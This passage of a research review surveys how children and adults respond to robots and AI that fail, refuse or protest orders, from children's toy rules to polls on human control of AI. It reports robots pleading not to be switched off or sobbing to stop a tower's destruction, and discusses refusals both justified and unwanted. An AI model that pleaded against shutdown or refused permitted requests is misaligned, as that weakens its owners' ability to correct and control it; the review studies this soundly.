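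### Whose orders count at home

A family robot answers to several people, who may want different things. Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024), in *Our business, not the robot's*, held workshops at a science museum in Indiana and analysed the conversations of six families with children aged seven or over. Parents and children filled in booklets about Haru, a small social robot, and then discussed their answers. In one story, a girl finds a plate of cookies. Families answered whether Haru may remind her when she can have one, and whether it may tell her parents, if they ask, that she ate an extra one. Other stories concern homework and a messy bedroom.

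Parents tended to adopt their child's answer on matters where they expected the child to have more say, such as finishing homework or putting toys away. They also gave way when they thought the child had a good reason. When parents and children disagreed, they came up with a third answer instead of yes or no, such as a compromise or an expression of doubt. Who had the final say varied with the subject, as it did for the children who worked with Pu and colleagues, and these families did not treat the robot as simply belonging to the parents.

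The booklets asked about privacy, and nobody in the cookie story gives Haru an order. If Ellie had told Haru to keep quiet, the robot would have to disobey either her or her parents. That change would test whose orders children think a robot should follow. Families' answers might depend on what the secret was about, since hiding an injury could do more harm than hiding an extra cookie.

Parents often decide what a real robot will be in charge of before their family lives with it. Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, lent Misty robots to ten families for a week. The robot asked children about their school day, helped them plan the next one and ran an activity for the morning rush. Families found it helpful, partly because it relieved parents of tasks such as giving reminders and getting children ready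 for school. Children in the design session were more willing to accept a robot replacing adults in this way. But the families were probably more favourable to robots than most, because they had already taken part in interviews and helped to design the activities, and four of the original 14 families had dropped out before the robots arrived.

Acceptance may also depend on who starts the interaction. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026), a study of robots that carry messages between parents and children, found that families valued choosing who starts an interaction, and that a robot could seem intrusive when it started one on its own. So a robot that speaks without being asked may bother a family even if it never refuses an order.

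### Rules that children write for their own toys

When children write a machine's rules, they have to decide what it should refuse to do. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 children aged seven to nine at five elementary schools in the south-eastern United States. Over two weeks of summer school, each child used a program called ToyTalk to make a talking version of a familiar toy. They uploaded a photograph of the toy and described its job, its personality and how it should and should not behave. The program passed these descriptions to a language model, which answered the child as the toy. The conversations took place on a computer, and the real toy did not talk or move.

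Xiao and colleagues analysed 71 of the designs. Of these, 58 per cent included a rule about respectful behaviour, such as not to use bad words, be mean or bully, and 38 per cent included a rule against hurting or upsetting people. Some children also told their toys to tell the truth or not to cheat. The rules were much the same for all kinds of toy, although the jobs children gave the toys ranged from doing chores to freezing time.

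Rules like these limit how obedient a toy can be. For example, a toy that must never say a bad word has to refuse if someone orders it to say one. Some of the children tested whether the toy would use bad words or do other things they had told it to avoid. A child who does this may be hoping that the toy will refuse, so researchers should not assume that a child who gives an order always wants the machine to obey.

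The rules may partly reflect what the children thought their teachers wanted. The children wrote them at school, on worksheets that listed useful words and asked what the toy could not do. Children inventing a toy at home, with no adult reading the result, might worry less about bad words.

### Toys that would not stop

In the Robovie study, many children objected when an adult put away a robot that said it wanted to keep playing. Children can be much less patient with a machine that carries on when they want it to stop. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave three soft toys made by the company Curio to eight children aged 6 to 11 in two design sessions. The toys, called Grok, Grem and Gabbo, used language models to hold open-ended conversations.

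The adults told the children to say "go to sleep" to end a conversation, but children tried other wording. A boy called Elias in the paper said "Go to bed", then asked if the toy could go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept suggesting things to do. He switched it off only after an adult helped again, and later complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

Other children became more forceful as the toys ignored them. A boy called Joon did not like a song that Gabbo was playing. He first asked, "can you play a different song?", then said "stop" several times, and finally said "go to sleep". In another group, three girls repeated "go to sleep" more and more loudly while shaking and banging their toy. Elias and his partner pretended to be police officers and told their toy, "Stop. You're arrested." When that failed too, they gave up trying to interrupt it and asked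 for a joke, which it told them.

The toys had a working off command, and nobody had designed them to resist it. But to a child who did not use exactly the right words, a toy that failed to recognise the command seemed much like one that refused to stop. In the incidents that Dangol and colleagues describe, no toy pleaded to stay awake the way Robovie had pleaded to stay out of the closet. The children also had their own reasons for wanting the toys to be quiet, whereas in the closet study an adult interrupted a game the children were enjoying. Children may therefore care about a machine's wishes mainly when it expresses them, or when those wishes match their own.

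Joon and his partner said Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, responded faster than the toy and interrupted less. The toy's soft body didn't bother Joon, who thought an Alexa inside a stuffed toy would be fine. Dangol and colleagues review earlier studies of voice assistants at home, which found that children often speak to the devices politely and sometimes describe them as part of the family. When an assistant mishears or fails to carry out a child's request, the child may repeat it, say it louder, reword it or add detail. Parents often step in and rephrase the request.

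The eight children in the design sessions belonged to a group that met to tell adult researchers what was wrong with new technology. They may therefore have been more outspoken than other children, and perhaps more willing to push a toy to its limits. Their reactions, from asking politely to banging it on the head, are examples of how a child might respond to a machine that will not stop, but the group was too small to estimate how common each reaction would be among children in general.

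### When the robot says it does not understand

In *Calling for Backup*, 59 children talked with Simon, a simple robot that could move in two directions and speak through a loudspeaker. After a short conversation, Simon told each child not to stand up yet and to ask it to call the researcher. When the child asked, a hidden operator made Simon reply "Sorry I do not understand" three times before it agreed to call. The whole series of errors took about 36 seconds on average.

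Many children kept trying with different words or a different tone. Some switched from an order, such as "Call the researcher", to asking politely with "please". The most common pattern, which 15 children followed, was to keep engaging with the robot after each error. But a growing number looked around for the researcher or stopped talking to the robot, and a few stood up or left the room, although the robot had told them to stay seated.

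Adults who faced the same routine in an earlier experiment also changed their wording and became frustrated, but they mostly gave up only after the third error, while some children began to disengage after the first. The adults did not look for the researcher. The children's behaviour was sensible, since they wanted the researcher back and the robot was only a means to that. It also suggests that children see an adult as the person to turn to when a machine fails.

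The errors did not change the children's opinion of Simon, perhaps because they had not expected much of it. Before first rating the robot, the children had watched six short videos of people and robots, some of which showed failures. In another study that *Calling for Backup* cites, only 20 per cent of children said that a robot's errors annoyed them, and the others accepted the errors because the robot was "still learning". The same excuse would not make sense for a robot that refused to do something it could do.

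### Blocking and hitting robots

Children sometimes hit robots that have not failed or refused to do anything. Researchers have seen children obstruct and hit robots in Japanese shopping malls. The angry robot in Kyoto was meant to prevent this behaviour. According to Dangol and colleagues, Nomura and colleagues watched children mistreat a humanoid robot physically and verbally, often to see how it would respond.

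A child who hits a robot may therefore not be punishing it for disobedience. One of the girls with the Curio toys banged her toy's head while telling it to "wake up", after it had failed to play a song. She may have been trying to get it to work. A child who blocks a robot's path in a mall isn't punishing disobedience either, because the child is the one refusing to cooperate.

Children can also test a robot without hurting it. In *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections*, families saw children include the robot in hide-and-seek and other games, or try things to see what it would do. To learn what a child means by shoving or teasing a robot, researchers need to see what happened just before and ask the child about it, because a count of the blows alone would not distinguish curiosity, repair and anger.

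### Telling a failure from a refusal

Children cannot see inside a machine, so they have to judge from what it says and does whether it is unable or unwilling to carry out an order. Two of the children with the Curio toys described their problems very differently. Elias said his toy did not listen, as a teacher might complain of a pupil. Nina, whose toy kept falling silent or changing the subject when she wanted a story, concluded, "Yeah, this thing does not work."

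Elias may have thought that his toy was disobedient and Nina that hers was broken. Elias may also have been speaking figuratively, as people do when they say that a car "doesn't want to start". A researcher could find out what he meant by asking him whether the toy had heard him and whether it could have stopped if it had wanted to.

In the ToyTalk conversations, Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy did not behave as the child expected. The table shows the three most common kinds.

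| What the toy did | Episodes | How children responded |
|---|---|---|
| Forgot or contradicted something about its character or the conversation | 36 | Corrected or reminded it in 34 episodes |
| Misunderstood, ignored or refused the child | 12 | Kept pressing in all 12 |
| Got a fact or a detail of a story wrong | 7 | Corrected it in all 7, and also pressed and tested it again in 6 |

The middle row combines failures with refusals, so it cannot show whether children react to them differently. In one of these episodes, a child asked a toy to make them happy, and when it refused, the child replied, "listen yes you can". The reply suggests that the toy had said it was unable to, and that the child did not believe it. A language model that says "I can't" may lack the ability or may be following a rule against using it, and even an adult would have trouble telling which.

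Another child seemed to suspect bad intentions. When a toy wrongly denied that the caterpillar in *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* had eaten anything on Thursday, the child wrote "you're lying" and told it to tell the truth. By contrast, preschoolers in the study by Stower and colleagues seldom thought that an unreliable robot made mistakes on purpose. The child who accused the toy may have meant it, or may just have been putting pressure on the toy. The teachers had also set the program to add factual errors to some toys' answers for one lesson, so children had reason to be suspicious.

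The children could have changed a toy's settings whenever it misbehaved, but they did this and then tested it again in only three of the 58 episodes. One child had made the toy a fisherman, but it denied being one. The child rewrote its purpose, asked "What about now?", and rewrote it again when the answer was still wrong. Most of the other children tried to correct the toy by talking to it. Talking was quicker than opening the settings, and changing the settings did not always work, so their choice to talk does not mean they thought the toy had a right to resist correction.

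Persistence alone is therefore a poor sign that a child thinks a machine is disobedient. Children kept pressing toys that did not respond, repeated themselves to a robot that said it did not understand, and gave more commands to the robot in Warsaw after it had openly refused. How children persist may be a better sign. Rewording a request makes sense if the child thinks the machine has not understood, while giving reasons, bargaining or threatening makes sense only if the child thinks it could change its mind.

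Researchers could test this by having a robot fail to fetch a ball and give each group of children a different explanation: "I don't understand", "I can't", "I'm not allowed to" or "I don't want to". They would record what each child said next, then ask whether the robot could have fetched the ball and whether it had been naughty. "I'm not allowed to" would be especially useful because the robot would be openly refusing an order but saying that someone else had made the decision. If children accepted that answer but not "I don't want to", they would show that they care more about who made the decision than about the refusal itself.

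## Experiments and surveys on adults' reactions to machines that refuse

Researchers have tested how adults react when a robot resists their orders and how much they trust machines that refuse. Pollsters have also asked how much control people should keep over AI.

### Ordering a robot to destroy its own tower

Briggs and Scheutz (2012), in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, had students at Tufts University order a Nao robot to knock down three towers of drinks cans, one blue, one yellow and one red. Under the instructions, at least one tower had to fall, and the more cans the robot knocked over, the better. Before the task, the experimenter left each student alone with the robot. The robot then put the last can on the red tower, raised its arms and said that it was very proud of what it had built.

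For half of the 20 students in the first experiment, the robot obeyed every order. For the other half, it objected when they told it to knock down the red tower. The first time, it said it had just built the tower, and the second time, it said it had worked really hard on it. The third time, it said "Please, no!", knelt with its head in its hand and made a sobbing noise. If the student gave the order a fourth time, the robot walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over.

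Briggs and Scheutz added an experiment in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014). Students watched one robot build the tower and then gave orders to a second robot, which protested on the first robot's behalf.

| Experiment | What the robot did | Students | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeyed every order | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | Protested about its own tower | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | Protested about its own tower | 13 | 8 |
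| 3 | Protested about another robot's tower | 14 | 7 |

About half of the students with a protesting robot (19 of 37) left the tower standing, although one of them had never ordered the robot to knock it down. The correct count may be 18 rather than 19, because the 2014 article gives two inconsistent figures for the second experiment.

The first experiment is weak evidence by itself. If four of the 20 students would have spared the tower whatever the robot did, the chance that all four would be in the protesting robot's group is 210 in 4,845, or 4.3 per cent. (The 2012 paper misprints this as 0.4334.) Briggs and Scheutz counted only results in the direction they had predicted. Doubling the figure to include the opposite result, as researchers usually do, gives 8.7 per cent, which is above the standard 5 per cent limit for statistical significance. The two later experiments make luck a less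 likely explanation, although neither included a new group with an obedient robot.

Even students who eventually destroyed the tower often hesitated. In the first experiment, eight of the ten who met the protesting robot sent it to another tower after it objected, and the other two had already left the red tower until last. Some students tried to bargain with the robot, for example by offering to help rebuild the tower, although they had been given a list of the only four commands it understood.

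On scales from 1 to 9, students were less comfortable ordering the protesting robot to knock down the red tower (5.0, compared with 8.5 for the obedient robot). They also thought the protesting robot understood more (7.9, compared with 4.1). In Warsaw, however, Pepper's refusal did not reliably affect how much children thought the robot knew.

Students who destroyed the tower reported about as much discomfort as those who did not, so discomfort does not explain the students' choices. In the second experiment, those who destroyed the tower were more inclined to think that someone was controlling the robot remotely. However, they said this afterwards and may have been justifying what they had done.

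The order was immoral only if the robot could be hurt. Students may have spared the tower out of pity or politeness, or because knocking down one tower was enough to complete the task. One student wrote that nobody wants robots to cry. Another wanted to knock down the red tower first next time, to "see her mood while knocking down the others". The robot also gave in after three protests, so the experiments show how well a protest dissuades people, but not how they treat a robot that never gives in.

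### The case for robots that refuse

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that a robot would be a poor teammate if it tried to follow every order. They list five conditions an order should meet before a robot accepts it. The table applies these conditions to the daycare robot, using invented examples.

| Condition | An order that fails it |
|---|---|
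| The robot knows how to do it | "Fold a paper crane", when it has never learned how |
| It is physically able to do it | "Lift the piano" |
| It can do it now, given its other goals | "Read us a story", while it is helping a child who has fallen over |
| Its role obliges it to do it | "Come home with me", from a stranger at the gate |
| Doing it would break no moral or social rule | "Throw the ball out of the window", above a busy street |

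Few people would object to a robot refusing an order because the order fails one of the first three conditions. Briggs and colleagues defend the other two by describing robots that do not apply them. One follows any stranger who asks it to. Another, asked by a builder for one more floorboard, rips a plank off the neighbour's fence. Briggs and colleagues also imagine a robot ordered to walk off a cliff. An objection will reveal the misunderstanding if the order is a mistake, and a refusal protects the robot's owner if it is malicious.

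Briggs and colleagues argue that robots should refuse commands openly rather than disobey in secret. A robot that appeared to accept an order but never carried it out would deceive people. They would misunderstand how it behaves and might stop trusting it once they found out.

The argument for refusal is strongest when the person would agree with it if they had the robot's information. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go when it is not safe. The owner presumably wants to arrive unhurt, so the refusal gives him what he wants. In another example, a robot refuses to fetch a beer because the homeowner is an alcoholic. He knows what he is asking for, so a misunderstanding can't justify the refusal. Defending it requires arguing that a household machine may overrule an adult for his own good, which is much harder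 to accept.

Briggs and Scheutz also point out that people disagree about what is ethical, so one owner may admire a refusal that another considers wrong. They warn that a robot that can move people by sobbing can be used to manipulate them, or can lead lonely people to give their affection to a machine that feels nothing.

### Matching the wording to the order

A refusal can also be too harsh or too mild. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) drew on politeness theory, which holds that people want others to approve of them and to leave them free to act. A refusal threatens both wishes, especially if it criticises the person who gave the order. Jackson and colleagues predicted that people would prefer the strength of this threat to match the seriousness of the request.

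In one experiment, 58 American adults aged 21 to 61 watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper replies with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

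Briggs and colleagues report that participants thought the robot's rebuke was much too harsh a response to the request for a hint. There was weaker evidence that they thought its question was too mild a response to the request about the wallet. The robot became reliably less likeable only when it rebuked the student who wanted a hint. Refusing gently is therefore less risky when a robot can't determine how serious a request is.

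Seeing all four combinations may have made participants more sensitive to mismatches, because they could compare the replies directly. They also thought the student had only slightly more authority than the robot. A rebuke might seem harsher from a robot that is plainly a servant. Pepper never complied with either request, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred it to give the hint.

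### Stories in which the order is dangerous

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) compared refusing with obeying. Each of 54 participants read ten short stories in which someone asks a robot to do something clearly risky. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate heavier than it is built to lift. The robot either obeys, refuses while expressing worry that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers a safer alternative, such as fetching a trolley. For each story, participants saw one of the three responses, chosen at random.

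On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 for the robot that obeyed, 6.11 for the one that expressed worry and 6.20 for the one that offered an alternative. The participants were mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, and about 41 per cent had some experience of robotics. Kuzmenko and Shvai accept that the results may not apply to other groups.

The stories limit the findings more than the sample does. All of the orders were dangerous, so readers knew that the robot was right to refuse, and they lost nothing when the crate stayed where it was. No robot refused a harmless order or mistook a safe one for a dangerous one. People who dislike most refusals could therefore have given the same ratings as people who like any robot that speaks up. Neither refusal was a bare "no", so the ratings also cannot separate approval of refusing from approval of showing concern or offering help.

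Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build a simulation for training robots to decide when to refuse. The simulation calculates trust with formulas, so its results for robots that refuse too often don't come from observing people's reactions.

In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) told 55 volunteers from two US Navy research centres a story about two warehouse robots. Both robots obeyed a worker's harmless order to move a pallet to an empty area. The worker then told each robot to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One obeyed, and the other refused, explaining that blocking the exit would break safety regulations. Participants rated the robot that refused as more trustworthy (3.75 against 2.84 on a scale from 0 to 5).

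They also rated it as slightly less predictable. The difference was 0.76 points on an 11-point scale, about 1.4 times what we would expect from chance, so it may not be real, but an earlier study by Briggs and Wasylyshyn found a similar one. If the difference is real, people may trust such a robot's judgment and still be less sure what it will do next.

Both robots carried out the harmless order, so the experiment did not include a robot that refused without good reason. Briggs and Wasylyshyn expect that a robot could lose the trust it had gained through unnecessary refusals and missed dangers, and they have begun to test this. They also cite research by Malle and Phillips, who found that people trusted a robot more when its decision matched their own moral view. Readers of these stories may therefore be approving of a robot's agreement with them rather than its disobedience.

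### A chatbot that will not answer

People who need something from a machine are less pleased when it refuses. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with an AI's responses. Some answers were correct and others false. For some participants, the AI refused to answer two or four of the questions. It either said only that it was unable to answer, or added that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

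Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they did not simply believe the false ones. The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals, from 1 (not at all satisfied) to 5 (completely satisfied).

| Refusals among the 18 answers | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
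|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explanations reliably helped only when refusals were rare, and satisfaction stayed low even then. Refusing some questions also did not make the AI's other answers seem more accurate, though it might have if people had seen the refusals as a sign of caution.

The chatbot refused because it lacked good information, while the robots in the stories refused because someone could get hurt. But Nahar and colleagues cite other experiments suggesting that this difference doesn't fully explain people's reactions. Pasch found that users rated refusals on ethical grounds well below ordinary answers, and Zheng and colleagues found that users preferred a chatbot that complied fully to one that refused, however it worded the refusal.

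Whether people can see what a refusal achieves probably matters more. Readers of the warehouse story knew that the refusal kept an emergency exit clear. The chatbot's users got no answer and did not learn whether they had avoided a false one. Someone whose robot refuses to carry a crate may also not see the benefit if the danger is not obvious.

People may also prefer obedience when they benefit from it. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, who acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. The AI systems followed unethical instructions more often than humans did. Afterwards, many participants wanted to do the tasks themselves again, so they may not have been entirely comfortable with such an obedient assistant.

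### Begging to stay switched on

A robot may also object to being switched off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this question with 85 people in Germany, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot.

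The robot joked and talked about its likes and dislikes with some participants, and kept to the task with the others. Afterwards, the experimenter announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time and said, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In half the sessions, the robot then cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of staying in the dark.

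Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot object left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Whether the robot had been sociable did not reliably affect this choice. Some of those who left it on said it did not want them to switch it off, or that they felt sorry for it. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about doing something wrong, or noted that the choice was theirs.

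The table shows how many seconds the others waited, on average, before trying to switch the robot off.

| Robot's manner | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Kept to the task | 14.4 | 4.3 |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest with the sociable robot. They suggest that an emotional plea was more puzzling from a businesslike robot. Waiting times in that group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few very long pauses may account for much of the average.

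Popular Science wrote in *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* that the 13 people "refused to comply", but nobody had ordered them to switch the robot off. The magazine also describes a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck in which a talking, cat-like robot begged for its life while a scientist insisted that participants turn it off. All of them eventually did. The two experiments used different robots, but the contrast suggests that a robot's plea has less influence when a person in authority insists.

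Nao did nothing to stop anyone from pressing the button, so Horstmann and colleagues did not test how people treat a robot that physically resists. Their results do suggest that pleading alone could make a robot less corrigible in practice, because its owner might feel too sorry for it to switch it off.

As in the closet study, the participants had little reason to switch the robot off. They were visitors with no responsibility for Nao, and leaving it on did no harm. They might have ignored the same plea if they had known the robot had a dangerous fault.

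### What the public wants

In surveys, most Americans want people to keep control over AI. In one wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, 80 per cent agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites 85 per cent from the Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, and reports that 71 per cent thought sentient AIs should be treated with respect. These views are compatible, because someone who takes orders can still be owed respect.

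"Subservient" is vague, however. A respondent who agrees with the statement may think that AI should obey anyone who uses it, that it should obey its owner, or only that people should be able to switch it off. Someone who wants a robot to refuse to throw a ball into traffic could still agree.

Surveys that ask more specific questions also find little support for AI that acts on its own judgment. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make unsupervised final decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults, in which 79 per cent said that a human should always make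 the final decision before any use of lethal force.

Many people nevertheless want AI to turn down some requests. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 American adults, 76 per cent said AI tools should not be allowed to give instructions for making weapons. Fewer opposed letting them give personalised legal advice (45 per cent against, 27 per cent in favour) or financial advice (34 per cent against, 39 per cent in favour).

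People who gave these answers may still want companies or governments, rather than the machine itself, to decide what it refuses. Morning Consult conducted its poll during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published by ITIF, the think tank that paid for the poll, takes its title from another result. Someone who agrees with that title could support a chatbot's refusal because people at the company chose the rule behind it.

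Of these polls, *The AI Safety Majority* comes closest to asking about correction. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation. But the question described the safeguards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, so many voters may have been thinking mainly of bioweapons. No published survey appears to have asked whether an AI that refuses a harmful order should still let its owner switch it off or change its rules.

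What people say they want from AI may also differ from what satisfies them when they use it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed people's own descriptions of how AI should behave and found that truthfulness came up most often, in 49 per cent of the answers. Yet the chatbot users in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with answers they thought less accurate than with no answer.

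How researchers recruit participants can affect such figures. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found substantial differences between a nationally representative sample and volunteers from Prolific, a website that many researchers use. Nahar and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so Americans in general may be more or less tolerant of refusals than their volunteers were. Their comparisons between groups are less affected, because all of the groups came from the same pool.

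### Developers' rules for their models

AI companies publish rules about when their models should refuse. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, includes the principles "Highlight possible misalignments" and "Refuse neutrally". A neutral refusal avoids the kind of rebuke that made Pepper less likeable when a student asked for a hint. But if the findings of Jackson and colleagues apply to chatbots, a neutral refusal may seem too mild when a request is seriously wrong.

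OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company invites public feedback partly to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. A model could refuse a harmful request without undermining this aim, but resisting changes to its own rules would undermine it. The word "subservient" in surveys doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of disobedience.

To see whether the public agreed with its rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible responses to each prompt. It then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and that the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI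 chose the prompts. It also acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so the agreement may partly reflect that training rather than the rules.

Models do not always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 2,360 prompts and found consistent gaps between the models' behavior and what their developers had promised. People who learn what to expect from AI by using it may therefore expect different refusals than its developers intended.

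## Whether children's intuitions last into adulthood

A hypothesis to test is that what people think of obedient and disobedient machines as children shapes what they expect of AI as adults, even if they also learn from using it. For example, a five-year-old girl who thinks the daycare robot kept the ball because it did not feel like throwing it might still expect machines to have wishes when she is 25.

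A childhood intuition could develop in three ways. It might persist unchanged, so that a woman says at 25 what she said at five. She might replace it, for example after learning how programs work. Or it might survive beneath a considered adult view, so that she can explain that a chatbot has no wishes and still feel snubbed when it turns down her request. If adults have simply replaced their childhood views, the claim is false, and studies of five-year-olds tell us little about how people will treat AI in 2046.

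### Why comparing children with adults is not enough

Most of the evidence comes from comparing children with a separate group of adults. In Reinecke and colleagues' first study of the boy, the robot and the toy bear, for example, the children were about eight on average and the adults about 34. The adults saw far less feeling in the robot than the children did, but most of them had grown up before Siri or Alexa existed, and nobody knows what they would have said at eight.

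Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in 2026, 70 per cent of six-year-olds and 30 per cent of 26-year-olds say that a robot can choose to disobey. The gap could come from age, if every generation drops the idea as it grows up. It could come from birth cohort, if people born since about 2015 formed the idea among talking machines and will keep it for life. Or it could come from recent exposure to AI, if children say this only while they have talking toys, and adults, who mostly use AI for work, have not changed their minds.

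| Cause of the gap (all percentages invented) | Age 6 in 2016 | Age 26 in 2016 | Age 6 in 2026 | Age 26 in 2026 | Today's six-year-olds at 26, in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing up | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Birth cohort | 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Recent exposure | 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 30 |

A survey in 2026 would give the same two figures whichever cause produced the gap. If researchers had asked the same question in 2016, they could tell whether the gap came from growing up, because six-year-olds would already have been at 70 per cent that year only if it did. To separate the effect of birth cohort from that of recent exposure, researchers would have to follow today's six-year-olds until well after the children had stopped playing with the toys.

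Recent exposure is a period effect, a change caused by events at the time of the survey. A period effect that moved everyone's answers equally wouldn't create a gap between age groups, so recent exposure can explain the gap only if it affects children more than adults. All three causes may act at once, and they are hard to separate. A person's age is always the year of the survey minus the year of birth, so researchers can't change one of the three and hold the other two fixed.

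If 30 per cent of the children, as adults in 2046, said that a robot can choose to disobey, that figure would not show whether the others had replaced their childhood view or still felt inclined towards it but overruled it when they had time to think.

In *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will*, Flanagan and Kushnir think that children may grow out of seeing robots as free agents, and their own data are consistent with this. But they acknowledge that growing up among interactive machines could change the culture, so that today's children go on seeing robots as free in some sense. They give the example of self-driving cars, which today's adults will probably treat as tools, while today's children may come to treat them as teammates.

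### Studies that return to the same children

The most thorough study that repeatedly questioned the same children about a robot lasted about three months. For *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?*, Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) gave Cozmo robots to Dutch families and analysed the answers of 342 children aged eight and nine. The children rated Cozmo after watching a 26-second video, again after playing with it at home for half an hour, and then about every two weeks until they had answered six times. Each time, they said how far they agreed with four statements, such as "Cozmo can think for itself" and "Cozmo does what it itself wants to do".

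The children's average rating of how much of a mind Cozmo had, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.88 after the video to 3.42 after the first half-hour of play. It was 3.43 two weeks later, then fell to 3.28, 3.24 and, after two months, 3.22, which was still higher than before the children had met Cozmo. These averages combine two groups. A group of 266 children started at about 3.1, rose to 3.6 and stayed near that level. The other 76 started at about 2.1, rose to 2.7 and fell back to about 2.1.

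These changes make it less likely that children's views of a particular robot last unchanged for decades, since half an hour of play moved the average by more than half a point. But a child can change her mind about Cozmo and keep a more general belief, for example that machines should do as they are told. Kühne and colleagues also did not ask the children to play with Cozmo after the first session, so some of the later decline may reflect boredom rather than better understanding.

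Two shorter studies had mixed results. Van den Berghe and colleagues questioned 104 five-year-olds before and after seven language lessons with a Nao robot, spread over three weeks. The children's average view of the robot did not change, but many individual children's views did. After the lessons, 35 children saw it as less human-like than before and 25 as more so. Michaelis and Mutlu lent a reading robot to twelve children aged 10 to 12. After two weeks, the number who attributed emotions and personality to it had risen from two to nine, while the number who described it as aware or alive had fallen from twelve to eight.

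A single meeting with a robot can also have different effects at different ages. Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*, questioned three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults before and after they met a robot. The three-year-olds were more likely than the others to attribute biological properties to it, though they did so less after meeting it. The five-year-olds and adults did not treat it as biological before or after, but the meeting led the five-year-olds, and to a lesser extent the adults, to think it could perceive more. Some childhood ideas about robots may therefore disappear by age five, while others are still getting stronger.

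Following the same children over time does not by itself show what causes what. *Robots as social companions* (Sharan, Peter and colleagues, 2025) used data from the Dutch families to test whether children who felt that Cozmo was a companion later felt more strongly that they were in the presence of someone. A simple analysis suggested that they did, but the researchers found no consistent link when they separated lasting differences between children from changes within each child. Similarly, adults may hold the same views they held as children because of their temperament or their parents, even if the childhood views did not shape the adult ones.

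None of these studies included questions about obedience, and the longest covered a few months of childhood. No published study appears to have measured children's views of robots and then measured the same people's views as adults.

### Children who have seen more robots

If today's children keep their views because they grew up among talking machines, children with more experience of such machines should already differ from those with less. They did in the Dutch study, where children who had more often seen real robots on television, in books or magazines, or online were more likely to be in the group that saw more of a mind in Cozmo. Age, sex, curiosity and trouble with other children made no reliable difference.

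This may reflect how the media present robots more than what it is like to live with them. Kühne and colleagues note that news reports tend to emphasize how advanced robots are. A child who has watched a robot perform on television might expect more of Cozmo than a child who has spent weeks watching it bump into chair legs. By contrast, the kinds of technology that children had used made no difference in Flanagan and colleagues' interviews about Alexa, Roomba and Nao. In both studies, the families had decided how much technology the children saw, so other differences between the families could hide an effect or create the appearance of one.

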